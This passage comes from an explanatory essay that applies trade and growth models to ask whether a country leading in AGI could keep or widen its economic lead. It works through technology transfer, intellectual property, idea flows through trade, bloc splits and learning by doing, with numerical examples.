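where n_L and n_F are the numbers of products the two countries make. A country can become richer by making more kinds of things, even if it makes no more in total.

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, proposed a theory of why the leader's wages are higher. In his model, workers in both countries are equally productive, but only the leader can make newly invented goods. After some years the follower learns to make each good and takes over its production because its wages are lower. The leader therefore exports new goods and imports old ones.

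*The Krugman model with product innovation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the derivation. The total number of goods, n, grows at the innovation rate i. Each year a fraction t of the goods that only the leader can make passes to the follower:

change in n_F per year = t × (n − n_F)

This is the Nelson–Phelps equation with goods in place of technology. The ratio n_L/n_F settles at i/t. Since each worker makes one unit of output, the leader's relative wage is

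w_L/w_F = [(i/t) ÷ (L_L/L_F)]^(1/σ)

where L is the number of workers. The formula holds as long as it gives a number above 1. Otherwise some of the leader's workers make old goods too, and wages are equal.

Take a leader with 100 million workers and a follower with 400 million, with σ at 4. Let t be 5%, so that a new good takes 20 years on average to reach the follower. Here is how the leader's relative wage depends on the two rates:

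| Innovation rate i | Transfer rate t | Leader's wage ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.12 |
| 30% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 30% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.12 |

In the second row, the world makes seven times as many goods as the follower can, the same ratio that the Nelson–Phelps equation gives for technology at these rates. But the wage gap is only 2.2, because people in the follower country can buy the goods it can't make. If innovation stopped, the follower would learn to make the remaining new goods one by one, and the wage gap would disappear.

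AGI would act partly like a huge increase in the leader's workforce. In Krugman's formula, more workers making the same range of goods lower the leader's relative wage. *Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) instead lets firms choose how many workers to put into inventing and copying, so a larger workforce also changes i and t, and the leader's relative wage rises. AGI's effect on that wage therefore depends heavily on whether the leader uses its AI workers to make more of the same goods or to invent new ones.

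### Tighter protection of ideas

A leader could also widen the wage gap by lowering t, perhaps with patents, secrecy or limits on access to its AI systems. Helpman (1993), in *Innovation, Imitation, and Intellectual Property Rights*, asked whether the follower could benefit from tighter protection, since it might encourage the invention of new goods, which everyone enjoys.

*Asymmetric Intellectual Property Rights Protection and North-South Welfare* (Grinols and Lin, 1997) reproduces the price formula from Helpman's model. The formula is almost the same as Krugman's, except that it doesn't count the leader's researchers among the workers who make goods. In the model, slower copying raises the price of the follower's imports relative to its exports and keeps more production in the high-wage country. In the long run it also slows invention, because the leader's workers are busy making older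 products that would otherwise have moved abroad. Helpman concluded that tighter intellectual property protection does not benefit the follower and may not benefit the leader either.

That conclusion depends on what people buy and how technology moves. Grinols and Lin consider goods designed for the follower's own market, such as medicines for tropical diseases. If the follower doesn't protect them from copying, firms in the leading country stop developing them, and the follower can lose more than it saved by copying. *In Support of the TRIPs Agreement* (Jakobsson and Segerstrom, 2012) examines the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and copyright, using a model that includes multinational firms. In that model, stronger protection in the follower leads to more innovation, more technology transfer and higher consumer welfare there. An AI company that felt safe from copying might also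 be more willing to operate abroad, but the follower would get the technology only on the company's terms.

### How a follower's progress can hurt the leader

Helpman's result suggests that a leader might have good reason to guard its technology. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) describes a case that Paul Samuelson explored in 2004, in which an industrialised country loses because its trading partner gets better at making the goods that the industrialised country exports.

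Suppose the leader has 100 workers, each able to make 4 computers or 1 shirt a day. The follower has 200 workers, each able to make half a computer or 1 shirt a day. Everyone spends half their income on each good. With trade, the leader makes 400 computers a day and the follower makes 200 shirts, so a shirt costs 2 computers. Each of the leader's workers gets 2 computers and 1 shirt a day, and each of the follower's workers gets 1 computer and half a shirt.

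If the follower then learns to make computers exactly as well as the leader, the two countries no longer have any reason to trade. Every worker in both countries can have 2 computers and half a shirt. The follower's workers have twice as many computers as before, and the leader's workers have half as many shirts, although their productivity hasn't changed.

Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Technological Determinants of Trade*, show that when countries trade many goods and the follower is a fixed number of years behind, the leader may lose if the follower reduces its delay. If the leader moves closer to the technological frontier, the follower always gains, because it can buy more of everything it imports. If both advance by the same number of years, both gain, which they suggest may be an argument for leaders to share their science.

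### Would an AGI economy need what others make?

In these models, the follower gains from the leader's growth because it sells something the leader wants and can't easily make for itself, though AGI might change that.

In the shirt example, suppose the leader becomes 100 times better at making both goods while the follower stays the same. The leader can make its own shirts by giving up 4 computers for each, so no shirt can sell for more than that. A worker in the follower gets 2 computers and half a shirt, which is better than before, but gains nothing more however productive the leader becomes. If the leader instead improves only at shirts, from 1 a day to 8, the price of a shirt falls to half a computer and trade is no longer worthwhile. Each worker in the follower is then left with only a quarter of a computer and half a shirt. So a country that sells the kind of work AI does best could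 lose from the leader's progress, as some models of AI predict for poor countries.

The price effect in Acemoglu and Ventura's model disappears if a country adds products as fast as its income grows. This doesn't happen in the model because each new product has a fixed cost of one worker's wage. Wages rise in proportion to the country's income, so it can't afford any more products than before. If an AI system can design a product and run the production line, the cost of adding one no longer has to rise with income.

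With σ at 4 and a 100-fold output gap, the income gap is 32-fold if the leader makes no more kinds of goods than the follower, 56-fold if it makes ten times as many, and 100-fold if it makes a hundred times as many. Acemoglu and Ventura also consider costs that rise less than proportionally with income. In that case, the price effect is weaker but remains, and world growth accelerates without limit.

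In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects the traditional exports of countries without frontier AI to buy a shrinking share of the world economy, partly because AI will help others make cheap products that are almost as good. In the model, the arrival of these close substitutes is a rise in σ. Leicht advises these countries to specialise in what AI economies will be short of, such as lithography machines, memory chips and skilled manufacturing. These positions are strong at first, but they depend on know-how, which AGI would be good at producing, and Leicht accepts that none of them is permanent.

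Minerals are harder to replace. If σ between a mineral and everything else is 0.5 and the mineral's supply is fixed, a tenfold rise in other output multiplies its relative price by 100. A price that high would make much more exploration, recycling and redesign profitable, and an AGI economy would have plenty of engineers to do the work. So σ may be below 1 for a few years but above 1 over a few decades. A large leader also has its own mines, so it would not need to import all its minerals.

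Land and energy help a follower only if it can sell their use to foreigners. Leicht suggests that countries offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for access to the AI those centres run. Such an offer is more valuable if the leader is small or its own voters won't accept more construction.

Human services may last longest, because some customers will want a person however good the machines are. Leicht mentions tourism, healthcare and crafts. But if machines have replaced the leader's own workers in other jobs, many of those workers will offer the same services. Tourism is better protected, because the leader cannot produce a foreign beach or an old city at home.

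Trade is likely to limit the leading country's advantage most in the early years of an AGI boom, when machines do only some tasks and the leader still depends on foreign factories. The effect would weaken as automation spread to more products. Owners of scarce sites and minerals could continue to do well, but many countries have little of either.

### Growing richer with a smaller share

A follower country can become much richer even as its share of world income collapses. Leicht expects countries on the periphery to do acceptably by today's standards but lose their influence. Coefficient Giving argues, however, that cheap imports are of limited use to people in poor countries who have very little to spend.

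The difference between purchasing power and share of income is clearest for goods in fixed supply. At σ = 4, the follower in the table can buy two and a half times as much as before, while its share of income falls from 50% to 3%. Suppose both countries also spend 5% of their income on a mineral from a third country that mines the same amount every year. They split the supply in proportion to their incomes, so the follower's portion falls from half to 3%, about a sixteenth of what it used to get, even though its overall purchasing power still roughly doubles.

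## How trade carries ideas across borders

In the price models, trade changes the value of a follower's goods but doesn't help it learn the leader's technology. In practice, countries often learn from what they import. If buying from the leader speeds up copying, the catch-up speed c depends on trade, and a follower that loses access to the leader's goods will also be less productive in later years.

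### What a buyer can learn from an import

A farmer in the follower country who buys a new irrigation pump from a company in the leading country gets more water from each litre of fuel, without needing to understand the pump's engineering. Imported machines and components raise productivity in this way for as long as the buyer can get them and their spare parts.

A local workshop might take an imported pump apart and copy it. Copying is easy if the improvement is in the shape of the blades, but hard if it is in how the factory treats the metal, because the finished pump reveals little about the process.

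Local pump makers can also learn from an imported pump without taking it apart. They lose customers to it, find out what a good pump can do, and talk to the dealers and engineers who come with it.

The foreign company might instead open a factory in the follower country. It then has to train workers, some of whom will later leave for local firms, and show local suppliers how to meet its standards. Or it might license the design, handing over the drawings for a fee, usually with conditions on where the pumps can be sold.

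If relations later break down, the farmer's pump will wear out, but the workshop, the former employees and the licensee will still know how to make one.

Some technologies spread more easily than others for reasons that have little to do with engineering. Romer asks why private firms have spread mobile phones around the world but not safe municipal water, and suggests looking at how technologies interact with rules. A phone company can put up its own masts and disconnect people who don't pay, but a water company needs a city government that will let it dig up the streets and charge enough to maintain the pipes.

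### Opening to goods and opening to ideas

In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991), Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer separated trade in goods from the flow of ideas. They considered two identical countries that start out isolated and asked how opening each kind of exchange affects growth.

In their first model, researchers need only their own skill and the ideas they already know about:

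new ideas per year = δ × H × A

where H is the number of skilled people in research, A is the stock of ideas they can draw on, and δ is their productivity. The stock therefore grows at the rate δH. Let this be 2%.

If the countries trade goods but researchers still can't read each other's work, growth stays at 2%. An inventor can sell to twice as many customers, which makes research more attractive. But manufacturers can use twice as many kinds of machine, which makes skilled people more valuable in manufacturing by the same proportion, so nobody has a reason to switch jobs. Both countries become richer because of the extra machines, and then grow at the old rate.

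If ideas also flow between the two countries, and the countries have invented different things, every researcher has twice as many ideas to build on. Growth doubles from 2% to 4% even with the same number of researchers, and it rises further as better prospects draw more people into research.

In Rivera-Batiz and Romer's second model, called the lab equipment model, research uses the same inputs as manufacturing, including machines. Trade in goods alone raises the growth rate in this model, because a laboratory can buy foreign instruments without understanding how they work. If labour and skills earn two-thirds of income, joining two identical economies multiplies the return on investment by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. If the return was 6% before they joined and people discount the future at 4% a year, growth rises from 2% to about 5.5%.

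In the first model, a follower grows much faster than a leader when they share ideas. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas, the follower has 20 different ones, and the two have equal numbers of researchers. With ideas flowing freely, each country's researchers draw on all 120 ideas and invent 2.4 new ones a year, which is growth of 2.4% for the leader and 12% for the follower. If the follower's 20 ideas were all copies of the leader's, the leader would gain nothing from sharing.

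The companion paper, *International Trade with Endogenous Technological Change* (1991), finds that trade restrictions between similar regions, such as Europe and North America, always reduce worldwide growth if the starting point is free trade. Restrictions shrink the market for each invention and lead both regions to invent some of the same things. They also change how each region divides its workers between research and other jobs. Between very different regions, this effect could outweigh the other two.

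### Why the extra growth may fade

In both of these models, more research means permanently faster growth. Charles Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth did not rise with it.

Jones's alternative is that each new idea gets harder to find as the stock grows:

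new ideas per year = δ × H × A^φ, with φ below 1

The stock of ideas can then grow steadily only if the number of researchers also grows. If that number grows at a rate of n a year, long-run growth is n ÷ (1 − φ). For example, if n is 1% and φ is 0.5, long-run growth is 2% a year, whatever the initial number of researchers.

Opening to foreign ideas still helps a great deal in this version. Suppose it doubles the rate of invention, so that growth jumps from 2% to 4%. Growth then falls slowly, to 2.9% after fifty years and 2.4% after a hundred, and the stock of ideas eventually becomes four times as large as it would otherwise have been. A change that affects only the level of income in the long run can therefore look like a permanent change in growth for several generations, so Jones's objection matters less for how long a lead lasts than it does for theory.

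It also matters less if AI systems do the research, because their numbers can grow much faster than a human population. The long-run growth rate would then rise with n.

### Learning from the firms that sell to you

Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum's *International Technology Diffusion* (1999) uses patents to estimate how ideas flow between the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Inventors pay for a patent in a foreign country only if they expect someone there to use the idea, so patent filings indicate where ideas are going. By the paper's estimate, research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research done at home. But its model assumes that ideas spread at fixed rates whether or not the countries trade, so the estimates can't show what happens when trade stops.

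*Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade* (Alvarez, Buera and Lucas, 2013) models how trade spreads ideas. People get ideas from those they do business or compete with. Trade replaces weak local producers with strong foreign ones, so people learn from better producers. In the model, shutting a country out of trade completely does large long-term damage to its productivity, while smaller trade costs do only moderate damage.

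Buera and Oberfield (2020), in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, develop this into a model that they can fit to data. A producer's new idea combines an insight from someone who sells in the country with an original element of the producer's own:

productivity of the new idea = z × (seller's productivity)^β

where z is the original element, drawn at random, and β measures how much the quality of the insight matters. If β is zero, it makes no difference whom you learn from. If β is 0.6, the value they prefer, a seller ten times as productive inspires ideas that are about four times as good on average.

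With one leader and one follower, the follower's stock of knowledge S_F changes according to

change in S_F per year = a × [(1 − m)^(1−β) × S_F^β + m^(1−β) × S_L^β]

Here m is the share of its spending that goes on the leader's goods, and a is the rate at which its producers have new ideas of any quality. Productivity is the fourth root of S under their main assumptions, so a leader with twice the follower's productivity has 16 times its stock of knowledge. For such a leader, the formula gives these results:

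| Share of spending on the leader's goods | Speed of learning, compared with no trade | Immediate income gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 times | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 2.7% |
| 30% | 4.1 times | 9.3% |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 19% |

The first 1% of imports nearly doubles the speed of learning while making almost no immediate difference to income. When trade is difficult, only the leader's best producers can sell abroad at a profit, and they are the best to learn from. As trade gets easier, ordinary producers start exporting too, and they bring cheaper goods but fewer new insights.

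These gains accumulate. In the long run, a follower that spends 10% of its income on goods from a leader twice as productive is about twice as productive as it would be if it had never traded. Its long-run growth rate is the same either way, as in Jones's model.

How fast a country learns also depends on where its imports come from. It learns fastest when it divides its spending among its partners in proportion to their knowledge, but buyers looking for the lowest price will not divide it that way. Buera and Oberfield point out that cheaper trade with a low-wage country could slow learning by drawing purchases away from a more advanced one.

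Ana Maria Santacreu's *Innovation, Diffusion, and Trade* (2015) presents a model in which firms must invest in learning to use a foreign component before they can import it. Growth in the variety of a country's imports is therefore a sign of how much technology it is adopting. A poor country might remain far behind even with no tariffs, because its firms can't yet use the foreign components on sale.

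### How much growth this explains

Buera and Oberfield applied their model to 64 countries between 1962 and 2000. They inferred the cost of trade between each pair of countries from trade flows and prices, then calculated how productivity would have changed if only those costs had changed.

Falling trade costs account for about 8% of the countries' total productivity growth without learning, and for over a quarter with learning at the most favourable value of β, 0.7. The model performs best for the countries that grew fastest. At a β of 0.6, trade accounts for more than a third of productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan. For China and India, which were among the most closed economies in 1962, the total gains from trade were more than six times the immediate gains.

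"Accounts for" needs some care here because the model attributes whatever trade doesn't explain to changes in a, the rate at which each country has ideas, and so always matches the data exactly. Countries that opened to trade often reformed much else at the same time, and the model uses no independent evidence to separate the effects of those reforms from those of trade. Buera and Oberfield call their method for choosing β "heroic". They also leave open whether producers learn mainly from sellers or from other domestic firms, and trade explains less in the version with domestic learning.

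In Jesse Perla, Christopher Tonetti and Michael Waugh's *Equilibrium Technology Diffusion, Trade, and Growth* (2021), firms learn only from other firms in their own country. A weak firm can pay to adopt a better firm's technology. Opening to trade raises the profits of the best firms, which can export, and lowers the profits of the weakest, which face foreign competition. Weak firms therefore gain more from upgrading and give up less profit to do it. They upgrade sooner, so the economy grows faster without any ideas crossing the border.

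The two mechanisms affect a country's lead differently. If followers learn from foreign sellers, trade with the leader brings them closer to its level of technology. If trade only makes domestic firms copy one another faster, it does so in the leading country too, so two otherwise similar countries could both grow faster without the gap between them closing.

### Does foreign research reach importers?

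The best-known evidence comes from Coe and Helpman's *International R&D Spillovers* (1995), which used data on 22 mostly rich countries between 1971 and 1990. Each country's domestic stock of research was its total past research spending, less depreciation. Its foreign stock was the average of its trading partners' domestic stocks, weighted by how much it imported from each.

Suppose the American stock is 1,000 and the German stock is 200. A country that gets 60% of its imports from America and 40% from Germany has a foreign stock of 680. A country that gets 20% from America and 80% from Germany has a foreign stock of 360. If imports carry knowledge, productivity should be higher in the first country, other things equal.

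Coe and Helpman found that domestic and foreign research stocks were both associated with higher productivity, and that foreign research mattered particularly for smaller countries. Its estimated effect was larger in economies more open to trade. They calculated that about a quarter of the worldwide benefit from research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners.

Wolfgang Keller tested the role of trade in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (1998) by replacing countries' real import shares with random ones. The random shares explained productivity about as well as the real ones, though they should have done much worse if countries learn from the partners they actually buy from.

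David Coe and Alexander Hoffmaister replied in 1999 that Keller's shares were not truly random. Drawing a random number for each of 21 possible partners and scaling the numbers to add up to 100% gives most partners a share close to 5%. Each country's foreign stock is therefore close to a simple average of the other countries' research. When Coe and Hoffmaister constructed shares that differed much more from one another, the apparent spillovers disappeared.

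The reply answers the charge that any set of numbers would have produced the result. It still leaves some doubt about the role of trade, because a simple average of world research did about as well as an average weighted by imports. You would expect this if knowledge spread as much through journals, students and travelling engineers as through traded goods. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2009) confirmed the main results with new estimates that allowed for differences in education, and found that the size of the spillover depends on a country's institutions, such as its legal tradition and patent protection. The evidence that foreign research raises productivity at home is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its benefits arrive through imports.

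### Splitting the world into two blocs

If imports carry ideas, cutting trade causes delayed losses that ordinary trade models leave out. Góes and Bekkers (2022), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, estimate these losses using a version of Buera and Oberfield's model with ten regions and six sectors. They sort the regions into a Western and an Eastern bloc by how closely countries' votes at the United Nations match those of the United States or China. In one scenario, they raise trade costs between the blocs until 98% of that trade disappears. In a milder one, they raise tariffs between the blocs by 32 percentage points. They follow the results of both to 2040.

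| Region and scenario | Loss of real income |
|---|---|
| Western bloc | 1–8%, median 4% |
| Eastern bloc | 8–12%, median 10.5% |
| India, without the loss of learning | 1–2% |
| India, from the loss of learning alone | 7–10% |
| All regions, if only electronics trade is cut | 0.4–1.9% |

India loses little at first because it makes most of what it uses. It loses much more over time because it is relatively poor and its firms stop learning from advanced suppliers. Russia starts out richer and has fewer supply links with the West, so the end of this learning adds little to its losses. Latin America, which the main scenario puts in the Western bloc, would lose 2 to 2.5 times as much if it joined the Eastern bloc.

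These losses are averages over all the years after the split. A loss from slower learning starts near zero and builds up, so by 2040 it would be well above its average.

At the median losses, the split makes the West about 7% richer relative to the East but leaves both poorer than they would have been without it. The West's productivity hardly changes, since in this model it had little to learn from the East. Both results depend on productivity data from 2014. Chinese suppliers have improved a great deal since then, so the East would probably lose less today and the West more. The model also omits the effect Rivera-Batiz and Romer emphasised, that a smaller market gives the leader's inventors less incentive to innovate.

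The size of the delayed losses depends heavily on β. Góes and Bekkers set it at 0.44 because that value best reproduces the regions' past growth. GDP in the model then grows by an average of 3.6% a year, matching the historical data, compared with 2.2% if there is no learning. At Buera and Oberfield's value of 0.6, average growth would be an implausible 9.5%. Because β is chosen to fit past growth, the model may overstate the effect of trade if poor countries grew quickly for some other reason, such as better government.

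Other models would give smaller losses. Góes and Bekkers note that in work by Jie Cai, Nan Li and Santacreu, knowledge spreads independently of the amount of trade. Cutting off trade would then not reduce learning, and Keller's results are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Renting AI without learning to build it

A company that sells AI as a service keeps the model on its own computers. Customers send requests over the internet and get back answers, computer code or designs, so they benefit from the engineering without needing to understand it.

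Customers who buy AI as a service can't take it apart as a workshop could take apart a pump. They can train their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation, which reproduces some of the original's abilities without revealing how its makers achieved them. A model that customers can download is easier to study and adapt, though the file doesn't contain the training data or the methods behind it. Customers also learn how to reorganise their work around AI, and that knowledge remains useful if they change supplier.

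In Buera and Oberfield's model, a little contact with the best producers teaches a country a lot. This mechanism probably works badly for spreading AI itself, but it may spread other technologies better than ever, because an AI service, unlike an imported pump, can explain how to make pumps.

AI services can also do research, which makes them resemble the instruments in Rivera-Batiz and Romer's lab equipment model. A follower country could invent faster by renting AI researchers, even if it never learned to build them.

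Suppose AI raises the leader's productivity growth to 30% a year, which in Buera and Oberfield's model requires its flow of new ideas, a, to grow at 48% a year. If the follower's own flow grows at only 1% a year and it keeps spending the same share of its income on the leader's goods, its growth eventually settles at about 18%, which is the leader's rate times a β of 0.6, plus a little for its own ideas. With a β of 0.44, it would settle at about 13%. Either rate is fast by any historical standard, but the leader still grows about 12 percentage points faster or more, so the gap between them keeps widening. This outcome lies between those of the two main catch-up equations, since the follower's growth has no fixed ceiling but still can't match the leader's.

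Now suppose that the follower can rent AI researchers at the price the leader's own firms pay, and that both countries spend a fixed share of their income on them. The follower's flow of ideas then also speeds up, and its growth rate converges on the leader's 30%. Its income is still lower, and it still can't build the AI it relies on. If the seller stopped supplying the follower, by choice or because the seller's government required it, the follower would keep the ideas it already had, but its growth would gradually fall back towards 18%.

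## When trade makes the lead larger

Trade also changes which industries a country has, and workers learn more in some industries than in others. If the leader ends up with industries where productivity is rising fast, and the follower with those where it has nearly stopped rising, the leader can pull further ahead even though both countries gain from trade.

### Learning by doing

Learning by doing is the improvement that comes from making something many times. The usual formula for it is

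cost of the nth unit = cost of the first × n^(−b)

If b is 0.32, each doubling of total past output cuts the cost by 20%. The gains from improving a technology after it is introduced can be larger than those from the original invention. *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (Young, 1991) cites a study of oil refining in which introducing new processes cut costs by 1.5% a year and later improving them cut costs by 4.5% a year.

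How learning affects trade depends on whom firms learn from. In the model in Krugman's (1987) *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, firms learn from others in the same industry and country, but not from abroad. Grossman and Helpman (1994) explain in *Technology and Trade* that each country therefore begins by making the goods it is relatively better at, then improves at those goods and learns nothing about the others.

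Suppose the leader is 20% more productive in machine tools, the follower is 20% more productive in cloth, and experience raises each country's productivity by 3% a year in the good it makes. After twenty years the leader is more than twice as productive as the follower in machine tools, and the follower has the same advantage in cloth. Neither has any reason to switch, so an accident of history can permanently determine which country makes which product.

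So far neither country has a growth lead, because both learn equally fast. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, which Grossman and Helpman also describe, workers in one industry learn faster than workers in the other. Say the leader makes machine tools, where productivity grows 6% a year, and the follower makes cloth, where it grows 1%. Machine tools get cheaper, which passes some of the gain to the follower, but if σ is 4 the leader's income still grows 3.75 percentage points a year faster, only because of what it makes.

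A government can break the pattern with a temporary subsidy. In Krugman's model, it supports a few industries in which its firms are almost competitive, waits until they have learned enough to compete without the subsidy, and moves on to the next few. This is the "narrow moving band" of the paper's title. Each success raises the country's wages, which makes the next industry more expensive to capture, and eventually the government is better off stopping.

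### Old goods for the follower

Learning in any one product probably runs out. Young builds this into a model, though he calls most of the evidence on learning curves "remarkably sloppy". Goods range from simple to sophisticated. At any time a country has learned all it can about the simpler ones and is still improving at the rest, and experience with any unfinished good helps with all the others. Growth in output per person is then

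growth = 2 × θ² × L

where L is the size of the workforce and θ is the share of workers making goods with something left to learn. θ counts twice because more such workers means both faster learning and more output that benefits from it.

In isolation, θ is always one half. If that gives growth of 2% a year, other values of θ give these rates:

| Workers making goods with learning left | Growth in output per person |
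|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 75% | 4.5% |
| 100% | 8% |

When the two countries start to trade, they compete hardest over the follower's most advanced products and the leader's least advanced ones. The leader's workers move to newer products, and the follower's workers move to older ones. If the populations are equal and the leader has a tiny head start, it ends up making nearly all the goods that workers can still learn to make better. Its growth rises to almost 8%, and the follower's falls to almost zero.

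The effect weakens once the gap is so large that the two countries no longer compete over the same products. Each then grows at 2% again until rising incomes lead people to buy a wider range of goods and the competition resumes.

Young finds that the follower's people can gain or lose over time, depending on whether cheaper imports make up for slower progress at home.

In Young's equations, a follower also closes a very small gap if it has more than three times as many workers as the leader, because a workforce that large makes some advanced goods as well as all the old ones. If the gap is already large, no population is big enough to close it.

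### A small head start in research

Much the same thing can happen when technology comes from deliberate research. Grossman and Helpman (1990), in *Hystersis in the Trade Pattern*, show how a small head start can draw all research to one country. Their simplest case, which also appears in their 1991 book, has six premises:

1. The countries have equal numbers of equally able workers. They differ only in how many products their researchers have invented so far.
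2. Workers can invent new products, make products that their own country invented, or make a traditional good, such as food, that never improves.
3. Every invention adds to the country's stock of knowledge, K, and the cost of inventing another product is the wage divided by K.
4. Researchers learn only from inventions in their own country.
5. Goods and investment cross borders freely.
6. People spend little enough on high-technology products that both countries go on making the traditional good. It sells for the same price everywhere, so wages are equal.

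Suppose the leader has 120 inventions, the follower has 100, and the wage is $60,000 in both countries. A new product costs $500 to invent in the leader and $600 in the follower. It earns the same profit wherever it is invented, because wages are equal and everyone buys in the same market. Competition among the leader's researchers pushes the value of an invention down to their cost of $500. No investor will pay a researcher in the follower $600 to create something worth $500, so all research happens in the leader. The leader's number of inventions then rises while the follower's doesn't, and the cost difference grows.

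The leader's output grows faster than the follower's, and the follower's share of the high-technology market shrinks towards zero. But the follower's people are no poorer than the leader's, because they earn the same wages, buy the same goods at the same prices and can invest in the same companies.

Whether trade makes the lead larger depends on the sixth premise. If people spend enough on high-technology products, the leader eventually has no workers left to make the traditional good, and its wages rise above the follower's. The follower's cheaper researchers may then compete for a while, but Grossman and Helpman prove that a follower of equal size never catches up. It may end up worse off than it would have been without trade.

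The follower's government could reverse the outcome by paying more than a sixth of the cost of research, which would bring the private cost below $500. The subsidy could end once the country's stock of knowledge had overtaken the leader's. When wages are equal, though, Grossman and Helpman doubt that the subsidy is worthwhile, because the follower's taxpayers bear the whole cost of inventions that benefit the whole world. A follower with many more workers, or with a natural advantage in research, might not need the subsidy.

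### How much knowledge crosses the border

The fourth premise does most of the work. To relax it, let the knowledge available to researchers in country i be

effective knowledge = K_i + ψK_j

where K_j is the other country's stock and ψ is the fraction of it that they can use. If ψ is 0, knowledge stays at home, and if ψ is 1, everyone shares it. The table shows how productive the leader's researchers are relative to the follower's, first with a small head start and then with a huge one.

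| ψ | 120 inventions against 100 | 1,000 inventions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

When ψ is 1, the head start makes no difference. In the long run, research goes to whichever country is better suited to it, for instance because it has more highly educated people. For any other value of ψ, the leader's advantage cannot exceed 1/ψ, however many inventions it has.

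That ceiling helps the follower only if it has some other advantage, such as lower wages. If wages are equal, all the research goes to the leader whether its cost advantage is 1% or 20%. But if the follower's wages are less than ψ times the leader's, its researchers are cheaper to employ however far behind it is.

The evidence suggests ψ differs a good deal between industries. Grossman and Helpman cite a study of semiconductors, by Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, which found that firms learned as much from foreign producers as from other firms at home. They also cite work on research in general, which found that knowledge spread faster within countries than between them. In AI, publishing research moves ψ towards 1 and secrecy moves it towards 0. The semiconductor result is somewhat encouraging for followers, though it comes from an industry where foreign rivals were not far behind.

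### Moving goods and moving ideas

Distance can protect a follower's industries because transport makes foreign goods more expensive. *Global Income Divergence, Trade and Industrialisation* (Baldwin, Martin and Ottaviano, 1998) combines this protection with partly shared knowledge in a model where two regions that start out identical can split into a rich north and a poor south.

Suppose one region gains a few firms. Its research gets cheaper, because more of the world's knowledge is local, and the firms' profits add to local spending, which attracts more firms. But having more firms in one place also increases competition, which lowers each firm's profits. When trade is expensive, firms compete mostly within their own region, so the effect of competition outweighs the other two and the regions stay equal. As trade gets cheaper, firms gain less by locating away from their competitors, and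 at some point the regions begin to diverge.

Leaving out the effect of local spending, the regions stay equal only if

ψ > 2φ ÷ (1 + φ²)

where φ measures how free trade is, from 0 when it is impossible to 1 when it costs nothing. With σ at 4, the condition gives these results:

| Extra cost of selling abroad | Smallest ψ that keeps the regions equal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
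| 10% | 0.96 |

If ψ is 0.7, for example, two equal regions can trade at an extra cost of 50% and stay equal, but not at 25%.

Baldwin and colleagues use the model to describe the last three centuries in stages. In the first stage, trade is expensive, industry is spread out and growth is slow. In the second, transport gets cheaper, industry gathers in the north and growth takes off there. India, the world's leading textile producer in the eighteenth century, was importing more than 70% of its textiles by the end of the nineteenth. In the third stage, the north does all the research.

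The south does no research in that stage, but its real income grows as fast as the north's because its imports get steadily cheaper. In one of the paper's numerical examples, real income grows 1.2% a year in both regions before the split and about 1.7% in both after it. Growth is higher after the split because researchers working in one place can use all of one another's knowledge. The north's lead widens during the split, then stops widening because both regions grow at the same rate. Whether the south gains overall depends on the share of their budget that people spend on manufactured goods. In the simulations, it loses permanently if that share is 17% and gains if it is 90%.

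In the fourth stage, phones, air travel and email make ideas easier to move, so ψ rises. When ψ is high enough, research becomes profitable in the south again and the two regions converge. With trade costs at 25% and the paper's values for the size of the workforce and the interest rate, this begins when ψ passes about 0.83.

The story fits the broad pattern of history, but it was designed to, and nothing in the model explains why the north should be Europe. It is more useful for showing that "globalisation" can widen the lead by making trade cheaper or narrow it by spreading ideas. An AGI boom could do both, with robots making goods cheaper to ship and AI systems making know-how easier to pass on. If the leader sold its products everywhere but kept its methods secret, it would get the cheap trade of the second stage without the spread of ideas that ends that stage.

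### Growth rates that never meet

In the third stage of that story, the follower's real income keeps pace because its imports get cheaper. *The Dance of the Dynamics* (Ji and Seater, 2016) describes conditions in which the follower's real income may not keep pace.

Existing firms do most private research (over 90% in the United States), and most of this research improves products they already sell. Importing a better machine can raise growth almost as much as if the buyer's country had done the research. But trade also closes some firms down. Which ones close depends on their current costs, and a firm with high costs may be very good at improving its product. Trade can therefore raise or lower growth in either country, or in both.

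The long-run result depends on how fully the countries specialise. If each country has stopped making what it imports, that pattern is stable. If one country still makes some of what it imports, growth may push the two towards full specialisation, or away from it until their growth rates differ by a constant amount. A permanent difference of one percentage point doubles the income ratio every 69 years. Ji and Seater think this may describe sub-Saharan Africa.

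An AGI leader could easily be in that position, since a country whose machines can make anything does not have to stop making what it imports. The record since 1980 is less discouraging for followers. After that year's wave of trade liberalisation, growth rose in developing countries and fell in industrialised ones, the opposite of what happens in Young's model. Ji and Seater's model allows for that pattern, but so much else changed after 1980 that the pattern is weak evidence about trade.

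### How experience can hold a leader back

Leaders sometimes lose their lead. Income per person in the Netherlands was about 50% higher than in Britain in 1700, but by 1820 Britain was ahead. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, explain this with the same local learning that normally protects a leader.

Two countries have equal workforces. The leader makes manufactured goods and the follower makes food. If people spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, the leader's wages are μ/(1 − μ) times the follower's, or three times as high when μ is 75%.

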